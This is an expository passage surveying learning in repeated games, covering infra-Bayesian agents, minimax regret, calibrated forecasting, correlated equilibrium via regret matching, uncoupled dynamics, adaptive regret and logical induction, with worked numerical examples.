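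After 100 pairs, the odds favour B by about two million to one. The player then gives each even bit a 20% chance of being 1, though it has never seen that happen and A gives it zero probability. The odd bits can't count against the incomplete model in this way, because it doesn't predict them.

Incomplete models can also describe opponents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, suppose a player's model specifies only that the opponent cooperates whenever the player cooperated in the previous round. Always cooperating guarantees a discounted total of 27, even if the opponent defects in round 1. Always defecting guarantees only 10. Tit-for-tat fits this model, but so do some opponents whose full strategies the player could never compute.

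### Bayes–Savage agents

*Attacking the grain of truth problem* presents incomplete models as an alternative to reflective oracles and raises several objections to the oracles. It considers their uncomputability the least serious, because bounded versions may be possible, and is more concerned that agents need a shared oracle, because bounded versions would probably not be unique either. The post suggests looking for a natural class of oracles in which an agent can use any oracle to compute, at least approximately, whatever it could compute with another.

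Playing against an equal is one case of acting in a world more complex than oneself. Perhaps the hardest objection to answer, according to the post, is that reflective oracles may not help in any other realistic case. If they don't, but are still the right model for games, there could be AI systems that do almost everything better than people but fail badly at games. The post describes this as unlikely.

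The alternative is a universal prior over incomplete models. Each model is a program that may toss coins and consult an oracle, and shorter programs get more weight. The oracle may give any answers, which represent whatever the model leaves open. Every program must produce an output no matter how the oracle answers. In the bit-guessing example, a short program writes 0 at even positions and copies the oracle's answers at odd ones.

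The agent does not use maximin. It follows a rule of the statistician Leonard Savage, minimax regret, which chooses the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here is the difference between what the agent would earn with the best strategy for the actual environment and what it earns with its own. For a strategy *s* and an incomplete model Φ, the agent minimises

max over μ in Φ of [best expected payoff under μ − expected payoff of *s* under μ].

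Suppose a safe option pays 0.5, and the model states only that a risky option pays between 0.4 and 1.

| | Safe option | Risky option | Risky with probability 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.417 |
| Largest regret | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.083 |

Maximin chooses the safe option, while minimax regret takes the risky one five times in six. Minimax regret's choice is also an equilibrium strategy in a game against an imaginary opponent, called Metanoia, who picks the environment to maximise the agent's regret.

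The post argues for minimax regret over maximin because of how the two rules handle learning. With slot machines whose payoffs could be anything, no arm guarantees more than the minimum, so maximin gives the player no reason to favour an arm that has paid well. Minimax regret, according to the post, would behave like the UCB algorithm, which favours arms that might still turn out to be the best. But it can recommend one plan at the start and a different one after an observation, so the agent has to fix its whole policy in advance.

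The post outlines hoped-for results about these agents but proves none of them. The first is that if an agent gives positive weight to a true incomplete model, its loss will eventually be no greater than the minimax regret for that model. This would ideally imply convergence to strategies that survive the repeated removal of dominated ones, and to Nash equilibrium under further assumptions. These convergence results would require, for each player, a computable incomplete model that is true of the other players and strong enough to be useful.

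### Mortal populations

Kosoy's research programme has also produced a proof about learners in mortal population games. Each role in a one-round game has a large population of players, who play against randomly drawn opponents each turn. After each turn, every player survives with probability γ, and a newcomer with no memories replaces each one that dies. All members of a population use the same policy to choose actions based on their own histories.

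The theorem states that some distribution of histories stays exactly the same from one turn to the next. In such a distribution, a share (1 − γ)γ^*t* of the players has completed *t* turns. With γ = 0.9, 10% are newcomers and 9% have completed one. Fixing these shares prevents histories from growing without limit, which makes the set of candidate distributions compact. The result then follows from Schauder's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself leaves some point unchanged.

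At such a fixed point, a player's opponents come from the same distribution every turn, so they behave like independent random draws. If the policy learns to respond optimally to such draws, then as γ approaches 1 and players live long enough to learn, the populations' average play at the fixed points approaches a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. A very simple policy is enough, such as assuming that the next opponent will pick a move at random from those seen so far.

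The players don't need to model one another's reasoning, because a player's move has no noticeable effect on the opponents it meets later. In matching pennies, individuals with different memories can each play a definite move while the population plays heads half the time. The lack of effect on later opponents also means that nobody can punish a defector, so in the prisoner's dilemma the populations can only settle on mutual defection.

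The theorem doesn't show that populations reach a fixed point from other starting conditions. It also applies to ordinary Bayesian players whose priors include all independent random processes, so it is not evidence that incomplete models work better.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed incomplete models into a theory called infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* again uses maximin, with "Murphy" as the name for whatever picks the worst environment that a model allows. The agent still has a prior over many models, and it averages their worst cases by weight. If an option earns at least 0.8 under a model with weight 0.9 and at least 0 under a model with weight 0.1, its value is 0.72. The agent therefore prefers it to a guaranteed 0.5, although its worst case across both models is 0.

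The theory also changes Bayes' rule so that later choices agree with the original plan. After an observation, the agent tracks what it would have earned in the cases the observation ruled out. If a distribution gave probability 0.2 to an outcome that didn't happen, and the agent would have earned 1 there, the update adds 0.2 to that distribution's score. This can change which distribution counts as worst.

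The strongest results for games concern zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) lets each model assign a set of distributions to every action. Nature may choose a different member of the set each round, in response to everything that has happened so far. The paper defines regret relative to the payoff that a true model guarantees. If one true model guarantees 0.4 a round and another 0.6, an agent with low regret must average nearly 0.6 or more.

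An environment that may pick the worst distribution at every step is equivalent to an opponent in a zero-sum game. For such games with finitely many states and actions, played in *T* episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound that grows as √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as *T*^(2/3). For a million episodes, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(2/3) is 10,000.

A general method for learning a finite list of models resembles a betting market in which each model has a bettor who profits when the market's forecasts stray too far from what the model allows. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. The bettor for a true model therefore cannot profit forever, and the forecasts must come to fit that model. For 1,000 models, the total error, measured as a squared distance between distributions, stays below about 12.2 with probability 99% over any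 number of rounds. This is close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating.

Recent work on related problems still has to deal with realizability. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026), which is not infra-Bayesian, has a regret bound that includes an error term for misspecified models, and this term vanishes only under exact realizability. Infra-Bayesian agents also need a true model, but it can be incomplete. A model that allows everything is always true, but with it the player is guaranteed only what they could secure against any opponent. A sceptic can therefore object that a useful model may have to be almost as detailed as a complete one.

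### What can be computed

The market method is computable when there are finitely many models and observations. But Appel and Kosoy write that their algorithm for zero-sum games is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √*T* regret. An existing polynomial-time algorithm achieves it only if the player can see its opponent's actions.

Bayes–Savage agents are further from practical use. The universal prior requires knowing which programs always produce an output, and no program can determine this in general. *Attacking the grain of truth problem* suggests starting with an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games, but the game tree grows at least exponentially with the number of rounds. With two possible actions and two possible observations per round, 20 rounds give about a trillion histories.

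Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). In one experiment, two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agent, the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a prior on whether the world is risky.

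| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with the correct prior of 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a wrong prior of 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with the correct prior of 1% | 0.4 |

The robust agent avoids the large losses that come with the wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds it loses as much as a player who pulls the worse arm 99 times. In another experiment, one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The agent always picks the second arm, even if the first keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payoff. They also note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would pick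 the same arm.

The agent handles only small problems in which actions don't change the state of the world. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average loss doesn't shrink.

### Opponents who are not adversaries

Worst-case reasoning suits zero-sum games, where the opponent gains from the player's losses. In the earlier coordination game, a player with no information about the other maximizes their guaranteed expected payoff by choosing A with probability 1/3, which yields 2/3 whatever the other does. If both players reason this way, they play the worst of the game's three equilibria.

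A player can do better if it learns a true model that rules out some hostile behaviour, such as the rule that an opponent cooperates after cooperation. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that expands a draft by Kosoy, argues that infra-Bayesian agents in repeated two-player games would typically reach Pareto-optimal outcomes without sharing an oracle. Nash equilibrium doesn't ensure such outcomes. But the argument is an informal sketch, and the post allows for exceptions even with two players.

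## Players who minimise regret instead of holding a prior

An infra-Bayesian agent can leave much of the world unmodelled, but at least one of its models has to be true. Another line of work in game theory drops this requirement by studying players who hold no prior over their opponents' strategies. These players keep a record of past moves and payoffs, and adjust their play until no simple change to it would have given a higher payoff in hindsight. Some of these methods come with guarantees against every possible opponent, so an opponent's strategy doesn't have to belong to any particular class. However, the guarantees concern averages over many rounds, and most of them don't account for how an opponent would have reacted to different moves.

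### Calibrated forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every forecast it makes, the event happens that often in the long run, so events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time. To measure calibration, we group the rounds by forecast and compare each forecast with the actual frequency in its group. Suppose a player forecasts heads at 30% in 40 rounds and at 60% in another 60 rounds. If heads comes up 14 times in the first group (35%) and 33 times in the second (55%), each forecast is off by 5 percentage points, so the average error, weighted by the number of rounds in each group, is also 5 points. A calibrated forecaster's average error goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

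Calibration is a modest standard. A player who always forecasts 50% against an opponent who alternates between heads and tails is perfectly calibrated, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every move. Foster and Young's impossibility theorem used a stricter standard, which compares the forecasts with the opponent's actual probabilities in each round.

A forecaster that follows a fixed rule without randomising cannot be calibrated against every opponent. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) credits this result to Oakes (1985). Suppose the opponent works out each forecast of heads in advance, plays heads if it is 50% or less, and plays tails otherwise. Heads then always follows a forecast of 50% or less and never follows a higher one, so the average error is at least 50 points.

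A forecaster can escape by randomising, provided the opponent has to move without seeing the random draw. Sergiu Hart found the simplest proof in 1995, and *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022) explains it. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could be nearly calibrated by announcing the true probability of heads each round, rounded to a grid of allowed values. The proof treats forecasting as a finite zero-sum game in which the forecaster wants a small error and the opponent a large one. By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, it makes no difference which side has to reveal its randomised strategy first. The forecaster does well when the opponent reveals its strategy first, so it must also have a single strategy that does well against every opponent. With this argument, 1,000 rounds are enough for an error of at most 0.1, and a million for 0.01.

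*Calibeating* (2022) points out that minimax proofs show that such a strategy exists without constructing it. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) gives an explicit procedure. It penalises each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If heads comes up half the time when the forecast is 30%, forecasting 50% would have lowered the average penalty in those rounds by (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. A large calibration error therefore always produces regret for not having used another forecast.

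The procedure chooses its probabilities each round so that these regrets stay small whatever the opponent does. With *k* possible forecasts, no regret exceeds √(2*kT*) after *T* rounds. For 11 forecasts, this limits the average regret per round to about 0.05 after 10,000 rounds and 0.005 after a million.

### Correlated equilibrium in Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare.

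| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has two Nash equilibria in which one player dares and the other yields. In a third, each yields with probability 2/3. Yielding and daring then both have an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, and the players crash one time in nine.

A referee can help them do better by picking one of three outcomes with equal probability (both yield, only Row dares, or only Column dares) and telling each player only its own move. A player told to dare knows the other will yield, so daring earns 7 and yielding would earn 6. A player told to yield knows the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding earns 4 on average and daring would earn 3.5. Neither gains by disobeying, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

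A probability distribution over joint moves with this property is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players randomise independently. The condition that nobody gains by disobeying the referee can be written as linear inequalities in the referee's probabilities, which makes correlated equilibria much easier to find than Nash equilibria.

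Foster and Vohra proved that players can reach this kind of equilibrium without a referee, because the history they have both seen takes the referee's place. Suppose both players use calibrated forecasts and always play the best response for the current round. In Chicken, Row then yields only when it forecasts that Column will yield with probability at most 2/3. Because Row is calibrated, Column's frequency of yielding in the rounds where Row yielded approaches the average of Row's forecasts for those rounds, which is at most 2/3. So yielding was a best response to what Column did in those rounds. The same reasoning applies to every move of either player, so the frequencies of joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria.

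Foster and Vohra's theorem requires each player to break ties the same way every time it makes the same forecast. Without this condition, both players in matching pennies could always forecast 50%, which makes every move a best response, and play heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Their forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, yet the matcher would win every round.

They also prove a converse, that in almost every game each correlated equilibrium can be reached by some pair of calibrated learning rules. Calibration alone therefore cannot narrow the outcome to a Nash equilibrium, and players can sometimes earn more in another correlated equilibrium. In a game with three moves each, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964, fictitious play cycles through six pairs of moves, staying longer in each pair on every cycle, and never comes near a correlated equilibrium. Calibrated players can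 approach a correlated equilibrium that gives the six pairs equal probability, where each earns 1/2 a round, compared with 1/3 in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

### Regret matching

Foster and Vohra's procedure requires inverting a matrix. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* introduced a rule that needs only a running tally of payoffs.

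1. It takes the move it made last and finds every past round in which it made that move.
2. For each alternative, it adds up how much more it would have earned in those rounds by playing the alternative against the same opposing moves, then divides by the number of rounds played so far. The result is its regret, or zero if the result is negative.
3. It switches to each alternative with probability regret/μ and otherwise repeats its last move. The constant μ is large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating.

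In Chicken, a player who dared would have gained 2 points by yielding if the opponent dared, and lost 1 if the opponent yielded. For a player who yielded, switching to daring reverses these gains and losses. Suppose μ is 4 and both players dare in the first round.

| Round | Row | Column | Row's regret | Column's regret | Row's chance of switching | Column's chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
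| 1 | Dares | Dares | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Yields | Dares | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 3 | Yields | Dares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After round 3, neither player has any regret, so they repeat these moves forever, in a Nash equilibrium where Row gets 2 and Column gets 7. If Column had switched in round 3, both would have yielded. Column would then have regretted not daring, and would have dared again in round 4 with probability 1/12.

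Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every player uses this rule, then with probability one the frequencies of joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. The frequencies need not converge to a single equilibrium. Unless they converge to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, they keep leaving the set, but by distances that shrink to zero.

Players need some chance of repeating a move, because without it play may never approach a correlated equilibrium. Suppose two players want to choose the same move but start with different ones, and each always switches when it has any regret. Both then switch every round and never match, and never matching is not a correlated equilibrium of this game.

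The paper gives a convergence rate for a related rule, in which the player balances its regrets. Suppose its regret is 0.2 for having dared instead of yielding and 0.1 for having yielded instead of daring. It then dares with probability 1/3 and yields with probability 2/3, because 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.1 × 2/3. The regrets added in the next round, weighted by the current regrets, then cancel on average whatever the opponent does. The average regret after *t* rounds is of order 1/√*t*, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. No rule can guarantee a faster rate, because an opponent's coin tosses alone produce fluctuations of this size.

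The balanced rule works against any opponent. The simple rule works against players who also use it and against a wide range of other behaviour, but an adversary who knows the rule can keep the player's regrets positive. Hart and Mas-Colell also describe a version for players who see only their own moves and payoffs. Such a player uses the rounds in which it chose an alternative to estimate what that alternative would have earned in other rounds.

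### Why these rules can miss Nash equilibrium

Three years later, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed why similar rules for reaching Nash equilibrium are hard to find. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments can depend on their own payoffs and everyone's strategies, but not on other players' payoffs. Both regret matching and best responses to calibrated forecasts are uncoupled.

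Their theorem covers rules that change strategies smoothly and without randomness, based only on the current strategies. No uncoupled rule of this kind reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered. Unlike the impossibility theorems for Bayesian players, the result assumes nothing about rationality or beliefs.

One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan in which three players choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point by differing from player 2, player 2 by differing from player 3, and player 3 by differing from player 1. The only equilibrium is for all three to toss fair coins.

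1. Raise player 3's prize for playing heads against tails from 1 to about 1.083. Player 3 is now indifferent when player 1 plays heads with probability 0.52, so the only equilibrium has player 1 at 0.52 and the others at 0.5.
2. A rule that always converges to equilibrium has to stand still there, so player 1 does not adjust its strategy.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and its rule ignores player 3's payoffs. In the original game, then, player 1 also stays at 0.52 when the others are at 0.5.
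4. The same argument applies to every player and to any probability near 0.5, so no player corrects its own deviations. In a system that returns to equilibrium after every small disturbance, the rates at which the players' deviations correct themselves must add up to more than zero. In this game they add up to exactly zero.

Player 3's payoffs determine where player 1 has to be, but an uncoupled rule has no access to them. Machines with a reflective oracle avoid this problem because the oracle's answers depend on everyone's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", which requires some coordination either in the equilibrium concept or in the way players reach it.

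Uncoupled rules do reach Nash equilibrium in some families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal its opponent's.

### Finding an equilibrium by random search

The theorem still allows rules that use memory and chance. In Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), each player holds a single hypothesis about its opponents' strategies, plays nearly a best response to it, and frequently tests it against their recent moves. When a hypothesis fails a test, the player draws a new one.

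In matching pennies, suppose the matcher expects heads with probability 0.7 and therefore plays heads almost every time. A mismatcher who expects heads half the time sees nearly 400 heads in a 400-round test and rejects that hypothesis. The players keep drawing new hypotheses until both are so close to 1/2 that their play is also close to 1/2 and passes the tests.

For any ε, suitable tests ensure that the players' strategies form an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time. Foster and Young's earlier impossibility theorem does not apply because the players are only nearly rational and predict only to within ε. Play never settles permanently, because an unlucky run of moves occasionally makes a player reject a good hypothesis and start searching again.

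The search can also take a very long time. If a hypothesis has to lie within 0.05 of the right probability, a uniform random draw succeeds about one time in ten, and two players both succeed on the same attempt about one time in 100. If a game requires ten probabilities to be right at once, the chance is one in ten billion per attempt, and each attempt lasts as long as a test.

*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) proves that when a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players can find it by remembering only the last two rounds. A player repeats its move if everyone made the same moves in both rounds and its own was a best response. Otherwise it picks a move at random. With ten players, two moves each and one such equilibrium, the players have to play the equilibrium by chance twice in a row, which takes roughly a million rounds.

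Later rules need even less information or select among equilibria. Players who follow *Regret Testing* come close to Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player game without observing their opponent's moves. In *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025), players also redraw their beliefs more often when their payoffs are low, and play converges to a subset of the approximate equilibria.

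However, a player may have no reason to use such a rule. Schipper's *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) gives an example, with Rowena's payoffs listed before Colin's.

| | Colin plays left | Colin plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena plays top** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Rowena plays bottom** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Top is always better for Rowena, and Colin's best response to it is right, so the only equilibrium pays her 13. Suppose Colin uses an uncoupled rule that reaches a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, in every game that has one. Rowena can play as she would if her payoffs made bottom the better move. Because Colin's rule ignores her payoffs, it leads him to play left, his best response to bottom, and she earns 15. Schipper proves that no uncoupled rule that reaches equilibrium in all finite games is a best response to itself when a player's payoff is averaged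 over those games.

### Mixed strategies that never settle

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium if both have vanishing regret, but their strategies in individual rounds may keep moving. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No-Regret Learning* (Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai, 2020) studies games such as matching pennies, in which both players have two moves and must randomise in equilibrium. It considers learning rules that respond to the opponent's overall frequency of moves and achieve the best possible rate, with total regret of order √*t* after *t* rounds. The strategy of a player using such a rule has a positive probability of never converging, even if the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy in every round.

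This happens because such a rule has to react strongly to tiny imbalances. In a million fair coin tosses, 500,500 heads is a typical result. Multiplicative weights, a standard rule, gives each move a weight that grows exponentially with its past payoffs. At the usual learning rate of 1/√*t*, with 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss, this imbalance leads the matcher to play heads with probability 0.73. The typical imbalance shrinks over time as a share of all tosses, but the rule becomes more sensitive at the same rate, so shifts of this size keep occurring.

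Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture, with support from simulations, that the strategies also fail to converge when both players learn this way. They prove it only for opponents whose play keeps a certain minimum of randomness. By contrast, Bayesian players with a reflective oracle who play matching pennies eventually randomise almost equally between heads and tails in each round.

### Opponents who would have reacted

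Regret measures how much more a player would have earned by acting differently while its opponents made the same moves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating against any given move. A player's average regret for not always defecting therefore equals the share of rounds in which it cooperated, so if that regret goes to zero, the share does too.

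Against a grim-trigger opponent, this player ends up earning about 1 a round, although it would have earned 3 a round by always cooperating. It still has no regret, because regret is calculated as if the opponent would have defected in those rounds whatever the player did. Two such players end up in mutual defection, the game's only correlated equilibrium, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian players can learn to cooperate forever.

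One could instead compare a player's payoff with what a different strategy would have earned once the opponent had reacted to it. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, call the shortfall adaptive regret, and it is much harder to eliminate than ordinary regret. Suppose Alice and Bob each earn 2 if they choose the same option, A or B, and 0 if one chooses A and the other B. Bob also has a safe move that gives them both 1 whatever Alice does. One kind of Bob plays A until Alice first plays B, then plays safe forever. Another kind plays B until Alice first plays A, then plays safe forever. Alice must make her first move before she can learn which Bob she faces, and if she chooses wrongly she can never earn 2. If she tosses a coin and sticks to the result, she averages 1.5 in the long run instead of 2.

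Excluding permanent punishments does not solve the problem. Loftin and Oliehoek consider partners with whom Alice can always recover, meaning that if she commits to a move, her long-run average payoff does not depend on when she starts. They prove that in some games with three or more moves per player, every learning algorithm still has positive adaptive regret against some such partner. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this regret can be almost 0.06 a round with three moves and 0.32 with ten. Bob causes it by steadily increasing how long Alice must stick to a move before he responds to it, so that none of her trials lasts long enough.

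If Bob's response settles within a fixed time, an existing algorithm that tries each strategy for longer and longer stretches eliminates adaptive regret. But this assumption excludes many ordinary learners. For example, if Bob uses fictitious play and has seen 100 rounds of A, he will keep choosing A until Alice has played B for about another 100 rounds.

### Logical induction and bounded inductive agents

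Two computable theories extend calibration to agents that reason about programs, including one another's. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as claims about what a program will output. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement proves true, and the prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader that computes its trades in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

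The market can handle statements about its own prices. Consider the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents", with a new copy issued every day. If the price stayed at 45 cents, each copy would be true, and a trader could keep buying at 45 cents and collecting a dollar. If it stayed at 55 cents, each copy would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. So the price converges to 50 cents.

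A reflective oracle needs random answers to deal with such cases. The market instead requires traders to change their orders continuously as the price changes, so a trader can't buy heavily just below 50 cents and sell heavily just above. The algorithm is computable but far too slow for practical use.

Diffractor's post *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* adapts Foster and Vohra's proof to apply logical induction to games. If players of similar computing power use logical inductors to forecast one another and repeatedly play best responses to those forecasts, their play approaches the correlated equilibria of the one-round game, so they would defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

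In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) judge actions by the payoffs the agent receives when it takes them. Each hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends a move in each round and promises a payoff for it. The agent also estimates its own payoff, and its estimates must not exceed what it earns on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it and may reject it only if the payoffs in those tests fall short of the promises. One way to build such an agent is to auction each decision to the hypotheses. The highest bidder chooses the move, pays its bid and receives the payoff, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money.

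These hypotheses don't have to describe the opponent's strategy, so the agent needs no grain of truth about it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can reject "defect and expect 4" if its tests happen to fall in rounds when the other player also defects and the payoff is 1. Two agents whose rare tests coincide can cooperate in nearly all other rounds and average close to 3.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem that generalises this. Bounded inductive agents can converge to almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. Some of these outcomes are much worse for the agents than mutual cooperation, and which one they reach depends on details such as when they run their tests.
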